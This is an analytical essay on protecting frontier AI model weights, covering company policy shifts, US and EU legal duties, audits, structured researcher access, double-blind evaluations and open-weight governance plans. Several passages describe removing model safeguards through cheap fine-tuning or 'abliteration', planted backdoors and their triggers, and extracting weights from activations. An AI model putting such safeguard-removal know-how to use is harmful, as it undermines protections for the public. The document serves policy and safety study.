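Anthropic had a stronger case on the actual risk. A cloud company caught stealing a customer's model would face criminal charges and could lose many other customers. Amazon has designed its servers so that its own staff cannot access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. However, the attacks on trusted execution environments published that autumn showed how much someone with physical access can do, so a good design makes such a theft harder without ruling it out.

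### From a requirement to a recommendation

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and removed the disputed list of attackers. This ended the argument over the policy's wording but did not settle how well Anthropic must protect the weights against a cloud company.

Anthropic made a bigger change to its rules for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. The 2025 policy required at least enough security to stop theft by states before Anthropic could train or deploy such a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan for these models includes security research projects, close monitoring of its internal work, and reports that outsiders review.

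GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide adequate protections. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks everyone should do.

That argument is reasonable when rivals have equally capable models, since a thief would steal the worst-guarded one. It is weaker when one company is ahead, because nobody can steal the same capability elsewhere. The new policy partly addresses this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, it will delay work as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. But leading companies are often only a few months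 apart, so this condition may rarely be met.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges the argument itself. Anthropic's separate safety roadmap contains public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. One is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 the company added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

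### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to projects that include alignment.

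Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for this race. If open-weight models are three to seven months behind, six weeks is between a fifth and a half of Anthropic's lead over them. But delaying one training run doesn't delay everything else. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the announcement but thought it didn't go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown that includes China.

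An extra six weeks is also short for major security work. It may be enough to fix known weaknesses, but not to rebuild data centres. Training is due to start about six months before the July deadline for Anthropic's main security goal.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A single day's trading is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons, but it suggests that a short delay for security doesn't have to frighten shareholders. A delay might be harder for a company with less money or a smaller lead.

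### Legal duties in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 made some of these voluntary promises legally binding. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.

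The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by promising SL2 and achieving it. But the state attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its published framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. A dispute like the one over cloud staff could now have legal consequences. The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

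New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the fines.

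The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers they aim to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code also lists measures such as encrypting the weights and keeping an inventory of every copy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

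| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a theft | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, if it counts as a safety incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Five days for a serious security breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

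California's reporting rule has a serious gap. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a frontier model but nobody had yet been hurt, the rule wouldn't require the developer to tell the state. The EU Code covers the theft itself, which gives regulators a better chance of warning others in time.

The fines differ even more. The developer in the earlier example saved $300 million a year by skipping a security measure, so a $1 million fine would make almost no difference. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion. The measure would be worth adopting if the company had a more than 20% chance each year of being fined the full amount. No regulator seems to have publicly fined a developer for poor weight security, so companies have little basis for estimating that chance.

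The Code's security commitment ends when a developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than at least one open-weight model. Open models follow closed ones so closely that a closed model could lose this protection within three to seven months of its release.

Ending the duty to secure a model's weights makes sense if theft is the only concern, because nobody needs to steal a model when better ones are free to download. It makes less sense if sabotage is also a concern, because an intruder could still alter the weights of an older closed model and harm everyone using it.

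### Audits and insurance

Outside auditors could check whether a company's security matches its promises. Anthropic's policy calls for an outside review about once a year of whether the company follows its main procedures, but not of whether those procedures work. The policy requires a fuller review of a risk report when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company, asks for one. It also requires one when the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

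An auditor who depends on AI companies for work may be reluctant to criticise them. Anthropic's policy says reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for work and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the choice of reviewer. These protections are useful, but Anthropic still proposes the reviewer. Auditors would be more independent if a regulator assigned them and set their fees.

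Amodei wants the law to go further and place evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. This would help them notice weaknesses they would miss on a short visit, but it would also create more insiders. One answer is to let evaluators examine logs, settings and access records without being able to copy weights.

Insurers could reward good security with lower premiums. Those that cover ordinary cyberattacks often require basic precautions, such as two-factor authentication for employees. They could set similar conditions for frontier developers.

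But insurers have almost no past thefts of frontier weights to base a price on. And if a policy covers the developer's $4 billion loss but not the $16 billion of harm to others, the premium will reflect only the $4 billion. Insurance would therefore correct the incentive only if the law also made developers liable for some of the harm from stolen weights, but it would be difficult to prove that a particular attack used a stolen model.

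Nuclear power offers a partial precedent for AI liability rules. Since 1957, US law has required reactor operators to carry insurance, added a shared industry fund and capped their total liability. A similar system could work for AI even without a long history of claims, though the cap would leave the public to bear the worst losses. Reactor accidents are also much easier to detect and trace than a copied file.

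### Shared standards

A common security standard would reduce the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. If one company adopts a measure that slows its research by 5%, it falls behind, but if all its main rivals do the same, none of them falls behind the others. Anthropic's 2026 policy suggests that standards bodies and auditors could support a voluntary standard until governments act.

Companies that help write a security standard may choose one they already meet, and foreign competitors may ignore it. Governments could make the standard a condition of their own contracts, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept a stricter version. Governments could also require it by law for models sold in their countries. The law wouldn't bind a laboratory that operated only abroad, so developers that complied would still be at some competitive disadvantage.

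A security standard also has to change as attackers improve. One that requires specific tools may become outdated within months, but one that only demands "adequate" security is hard to enforce. A compromise is to specify which attackers a developer must stop, regularly test whether its defenses stop them, and update the list of recommended tools more often than the law.

### Help from governments

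Governments could share more of their classified warnings with developers, such as when a foreign group is targeting a particular supplier. Agencies are often reluctant because sharing a warning could reveal how they obtained the information. They can sometimes avoid revealing that by telling a company what to block without explaining why, or by briefing a few employees with security clearances.

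Vetting staff is harder because many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get a US security clearance. A strict rule could exclude some of the people best able to improve security. The Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models had a similar effect, since they initially covered the company's own foreign employees. A narrower system would vet only people who can copy or alter weights, with a separate check for foreign citizens. If this meant vetting 100 people instead of 3,000, the checks could be much more thorough.

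The most drastic option is for governments to host frontier weights in their own secure facilities. OpenAI set a small precedent in 2025 when it installed one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. A national laboratory already has guards, staff with security clearances, and experience protecting secrets from foreign states.

Government facilities are also vulnerable to theft, however. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen personnel records covering more than 21 million people, including information from security clearance investigations. Moving every frontier model into a few government sites would also create very attractive targets and give officials great power over who could use the models.

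Keeping only the most dangerous unreleased models in a government facility would reduce both problems. The developer could still run its commercial models elsewhere, and an independent body could approve and record the government's own use. Researchers would still face the delays of working in a classified building, and some might refuse to work there. If a company wants to sell a model to millions of customers, the facility would protect only the copy kept inside it.

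## Can frontier weights stay locked while safety research stays open?

Developers can support most safety research without releasing a frontier model's weights, by running experiments on their own machines and sending researchers the results. The tools for this exist, but developers seldom let outsiders do more than send prompts. Keeping the research open is a separate problem, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful, and competitors can copy them.

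### Who has proposed what

A compromise, usually called structured access, lets outsiders use or study a model under set conditions without receiving its weights. The developer keeps the weights secure, and researchers publish their methods, tools, tests and results. Proposals differ mainly in what outsiders receive.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) think outside specialists who test models for dangerous abilities before release should sometimes be able to examine a model's internal calculations, through an API or on the developer's premises. A group that includes Google DeepMind has tried a version of this access that also hides the outsiders' test from the developer.

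In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a substitute for open frontier weights. The law would require any company that releases a frontier model to publish the weights of a small "analog" model one to three months later. The analog would have 0.5–5% as many parameters, be trained on the same data, and then be distilled from the large model.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer can show it to be. They would let approved scientists download some of the riskier models, so this version keeps the weights less secure than the others do.

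### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What a researcher can do | Main limit or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Look for dangerous abilities, jailbreaks and bad behaviour | Can miss rare behaviour |
| The model's written reasoning, and versions without refusals or filters | Tell a model that can't answer from one that won't | An unrestricted version could help an attacker |
| Output probabilities | Measure how likely a rare answer is | Can reveal the model's size and design |
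| Fine-tuning | Draw out hidden abilities and test how easily safeguards come off | Can produce a dangerous version |
| Internal activations and gradients | Study how the model reaches an answer, and attack it more effectively | Can reveal some of the weights |
| A full copy of the weights | Run any experiment and repeat it years later | The file can leak |

Charnock and colleagues call the first two rows black-box access, the next two grey-box and the fifth white-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but classes access to the model's raw reasoning as grey-box instead of black-box. Two companies could therefore both promise "black-box access" and provide different things.

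Output probabilities, the model's estimates for each possible next token, help testers find rare behaviour that prompting is slow to reveal. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who tries 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. With output probabilities, the tester can calculate the answer's likelihood from a single run by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for the exact wording the tester checks, so testers still need ordinary prompting.

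Fine-tuning lets researchers see what a model could do without its safeguards, but it does so by removing them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through its ordinary fine-tuning API, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. A developer that offers fine-tuning for research therefore has to control who can use the altered model afterwards.

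Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it runs. Gradients show how a small change in one of the model's numbers would change its answer. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, rely heavily on both.

### How much do researchers lose with less access?

Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which researchers who interfered with a model's internal calculations found dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. They also report that testers can't reliably use prompts alone to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that start only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, testers would have a trillion combinations to try. Some of this research used open-weight models, because outsiders can rarely run such experiments on closed ones. It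 therefore shows that prompting can miss important things, but not how often it does so on today's frontier models.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) goes further and concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models. One reason is that their developers release too little information for anyone to rule out other explanations for a result. This criticism is fair for closed models as companies now sell them, but a developer could answer much of it by keeping old versions available and telling researchers how each version was trained and what filters it had.

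*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that some interpretability and alignment research needs internal information that ordinary APIs don't provide. But researchers who need activations don't necessarily need a copy of the weights. They can send their code to the developer, which runs it beside the model and returns the result. Suppose a model has 100 layers and passes 16,384 numbers between them for each token, at two bytes per number. Sending out all these activations would take about 3.3 megabytes per token. If outgoing data were limited to 1 megabyte per second, sending the activations for a 1,000-token document would take about 55 minutes. A finished probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of traits such as dishonesty in one layer, would be only about 33 kilobytes.

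Sending out less data also protects the weights. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights. Anyone who sees enough inputs and their exact outputs can solve for the table with algebra. For the model in this example, about 16,384 tokens might be enough for one layer. Unlimited access to activations is therefore almost as sensitive as access to the weight file. The developer has to check outgoing data, and researchers lose some freedom to explore.

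The length of outside testers' access matters as much as its depth. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

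### Do findings from open models carry over?

If safety methods developed on open models also work on closed ones, researchers need much less access to the closed ones. Upadhyay and colleagues collect evidence that the methods transfer, mostly for steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a steering vector that suppressed it. They then translated the vector for two models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters that had the same kind of backdoor. The backdoor's success rate in both fell from nearly 100% to less than 5%. In a second experiment, vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters worked about as well in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as vectors made for it. Both experiments cost less than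 $80 in computing.

These results are good, but the target models were at most eight times as large as the ones the vectors came from. An analog with 0.5–5% of a frontier model's parameters would require transfer to a model 20 to 200 times as large. Upadhyay and colleagues predict that this will work because models seem to develop similar internal structures as they grow. They all work at Martian, an AI company, and one of them also led the first experiment.

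The analogs would have their own risks. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000 to make, but a model the size of Kimi K3 would need one with 14 to 140 billion. That analog would contain much of the larger model's dangerous knowledge, and anyone could remove its refusals. Competitors would also get an already distilled model for free. The proposal includes a security check before release, and some analogs might have to be withheld as a result.

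Large open-weight models may be a better stand-in. Researchers can already test a method on Kimi K3, a very large model that is only months behind the frontier, though it is still uncertain how much differences in training affect the result. It would be sensible to develop methods on open models, then use a short period of access to a closed model to check whether they still work. This would make the most of scarce access, but it depends on someone continuing to publish strong models.

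### Access that already exists

**Researcher programmes** are the simplest form of access. OpenAI and Anthropic give some outside researchers free API credits, and OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 per project. Credits make research cheaper, but they generally give researchers the same access as paying customers.

**Government testers** get deeper access. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with its government partners during critical phases of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names CAISI, AISI and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research as examples of deeper access, but describes access to models' internal workings as "highly limited" overall.

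Most of this testing is voluntary, so a developer can stop cooperating. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Financial Times sources cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The EU's Code commits signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" but does not define "sufficient", so a company and its evaluator can honestly disagree about whether a week of prompting is enough.

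Developers have real reasons for caution. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, list seven security risks from outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and accounts that still work after a test has ended. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another. Ordinary precautions, such as accounts that expire automatically and records of everything a tester does, reduce most of these risks.

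**Remote interpretability platforms** let researchers work with a model's activations without running the model themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University that received a $9 million US government grant in 2024, hosts large open-weight models on shared machines. Researchers send it code that reads or changes activations, and it returns the results. This saves them the cost of hardware. The platform's models are already public, so it doesn't have to protect the weights. A closed developer could offer a similar service with checks on the data that leaves its servers.

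OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for research on private data, has built part of what such a service would need. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) explains that a researcher using OpenMined's PySyft software proposes a question to the model's owner. If the owner approves it, the researcher gets the answer and learns nothing else about the system. This protects the owner well, but it also lets the owner reject embarrassing questions.

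### Testing a private model with a private test

An outside evaluator usually has to either send its test questions to the developer, who could train the next model on them, or receive the developer's model, whose weights could then leak. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both risks, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026.

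Google and the evaluators put their material into a secure enclave (also called a TEE) on a machine with an Nvidia H100 chip. PySyft managed the submission and approval of each side's code, and the enclave then ran the test. Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

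The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the first, AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unpublished safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. In the second, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore.

This was real progress from a 2024 trial, in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute tested the method on the old GPT-2 model with part of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* calls that trial small-scale. Both sides had secrets to protect in 2026, but neither did in the 2024 trial.

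The 2026 pilot avoided the hardest problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025, and its makers are generous in calling it "frontier class". The evaluators used only prompts, the shallowest kind of access. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, so the weights never left Google's machines, but the evaluators had to trust hardware controlled by the company they were testing. The physical attacks on TEEs make this a real weakness, though Google would be risking a great deal just to see a few test questions. A neutral data centre would be fairer to evaluators, but the weights would then have to leave Google's control.

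### Ideas are harder to keep in than weights

Securing model weights doesn't protect the ideas behind them. A 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. That is six more than RAND's list for weights. Someone can reveal an important idea in a conversation at a party. The 20 experts who advised the project worried most about people, including employees who say too much in conference talks.

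A stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. It is therefore worth much more to a rival laboratory than to a criminal.

Some of these methods come from safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly to make AI systems do what people want. It later helped turn language models into useful assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite RLHF as an example of an idea that would have given a lasting advantage to anyone who stole it before publication.

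Other safety results help competitors much less.

| Result | Help in building a stronger model | Other danger |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and incident reports | Little | May point attackers to a weakness |
| Test questions | Some, since developers can train on them | May describe dangerous tasks in detail |
| Methods for monitoring a model or limiting egress | Little | Attackers can look for gaps |
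| Findings about a model's internal workings | Some | May show how to remove safeguards |
| Training methods such as RLHF | Potentially a great deal | Few |

Research of the kind in the fourth row has already been misused. In 2024, researchers showed that refusals in many models depend on a single pattern in the activations. Other people used this finding to make "abliterated" models, which have that pattern removed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared since its release. Editing a model this way requires its weights, so locking them makes it safer to publish research on how a closed model works, although the same research may still be dangerous for open models.

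Strict protection for ideas would end much of this openness. A company at the fourth of RAND's five levels for protecting ideas reviews what employees publish and restricts their foreign travel. The fifth level bans remote work on protected ideas and includes living quarters on site. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company can reasonably choose different levels for weights and ideas, such as SL4 for its weights and the second level for its ideas. That combination is close to the middle path. It would work best if the people who publish safety research knew few of the company's other secrets.

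Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately take no position on who should decide what to publish, and assume that companies will choose which ideas to protect. A company knows its own research best, but it can present a commercial secret as a safety concern. Biologists have tried outside review. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. Three months later it supported publishing revised versions of both papers. By then many scientists knew the main findings, because one of the researchers had presented them at a conference before the board acted.

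A reasonable rule would be to publish safety results by default and send only those that might be risky to publish to a small panel that included outsiders and had a fixed deadline. The panel could ask how widely a method applies and how soon others would find it anyway. If competitors would discover a training method within three months, keeping it secret would give a company at most a three-month lead, during which every other developer's models would lack the safety improvement.

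### Gomes's alternative: open weights and governed chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks locking up weights may make the world less safe, because people who lose access to a model and have no supervised alternative move to suppliers that nobody monitors.

Gomes supports this with two main pieces of evidence. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. And in a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools that their organisation had banned. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither involved a ban on open-weight models. They also don't show how many people the restrictions stopped, which determines whether a restriction reduces harm overall.

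The argument is also weaker against structured access than against a simple ban. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where someone can audit them. Some would still leave, mainly to avoid oversight.

Gomes would rather let the weights spread and control the chips, with FlexHEG-style processors and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The chips would begin with three rules:

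1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only as approved copies on verified hardware.
3. Chips report regularly that they comply, and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

The new body would review these records routinely and investigate anything that looked wrong, such as computing that didn't match the owner's declaration. Penalties would start with closer monitoring and rise to the loss of certification. In serious cases, member states could cut off the supply of chips.

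The starting rules have two problems. The first rule covers only large training runs, so it would miss the removal of a model's safeguards, which Gomes accepts takes very little computing. The second rule conflicts with openness, because people can't freely download and use a model that runs only as an approved copy. For the most capable models, Gomes's proposal is closer to locked weights than its title suggests.

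### How tiered release would work

Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biology to set risk thresholds and testing methods. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a threshold but still had clear scientific value, its developer could let approved researchers download the weights or offer a sandbox where people can work with the model but can't copy it.

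A common standard would address an inconsistency between developers. In 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Soon afterwards DeepSeek published an updated R1, which Özcan and colleagues say scored higher on general benchmarks, though they acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure the same risks. Nobody had tested both models against one threshold, and each company decided for itself what precautions to take. But if one major developer ignored the standard, users could get a similar model there, whatever tier the others chose.

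Approved downloads are the plan's weakest part. Özcan and colleagues compare them to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to health data from half a million volunteers. But Meta's LLaMA leaked after a similar offer to researchers. If 500 approved users each had a 0.1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. UK Biobank has moved towards having scientists analyse data on a remote platform instead of downloading it. Sandboxes follow the same principle and suit dangerous models much better than downloads do.

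### Old chips, concentrated power and countries without computing

| Test | Open weights on governed chips | Tiered release |
|---|---|---|
| Old chips | They escape the rules for years | They don't affect the release decision, but can run any leaked copy |
| Concentrated power | Chipmakers and whoever controls the rules | Developers and whoever sets the thresholds |
| Countries without their own computing power | Can download models, but can't run the largest | Keep smaller open models, and depend on foreign hosts for the rest |

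Gomes compares replacing old chips to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty worked even though it allowed many years for the transition. But ozone damage depends on the total amount of the chemicals, so every reduction helped, whereas a criminal needs only one uncontrolled machine to run a dangerous model. Tiered release could start sooner because it needs no new chips, but it can't restrict models that are already public.

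Both plans would concentrate power. Gomes admits that chip controls would only change where it lies, since a few companies design and make nearly all advanced chips. The proposed safeguards include requiring several parties to approve any restriction, keeping public logs, making rules expire unless governments renew them, and giving civil society groups a seat in the new body. These would make abuse harder but take a long time to negotiate. For example, the IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty that greatly strengthened its role followed only in 1968. Tiered release needs fewer new rules and institutions, but the institutes best able to set its thresholds are mostly in rich countries. Özcan and colleagues also concede that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

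Gomes is most persuasive about countries without their own computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China has about 15%. An open-weight model lets a country without GPUs adapt AI to its own languages and laws without sending its data abroad.

But such a country can run only small models on its ordinary servers. Most of these would probably stay in the lowest tier of the Centre for Future Generations' plan, so tiered release might take little away. Governed chips wouldn't help, because the country has no advanced chips to govern. Under both plans, it would need a foreign host to use a frontier model. The US order of June 2026, which cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, showed how quickly that access can end. Gomes's proposals for shared funding and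 regional oversight bodies, under organisations such as the African Union, address this problem better than open weights or tiers alone. If the shared funding also paid for regional data centres, researchers there could study frontier models through structured access, provided developers trusted those sites with the weights.
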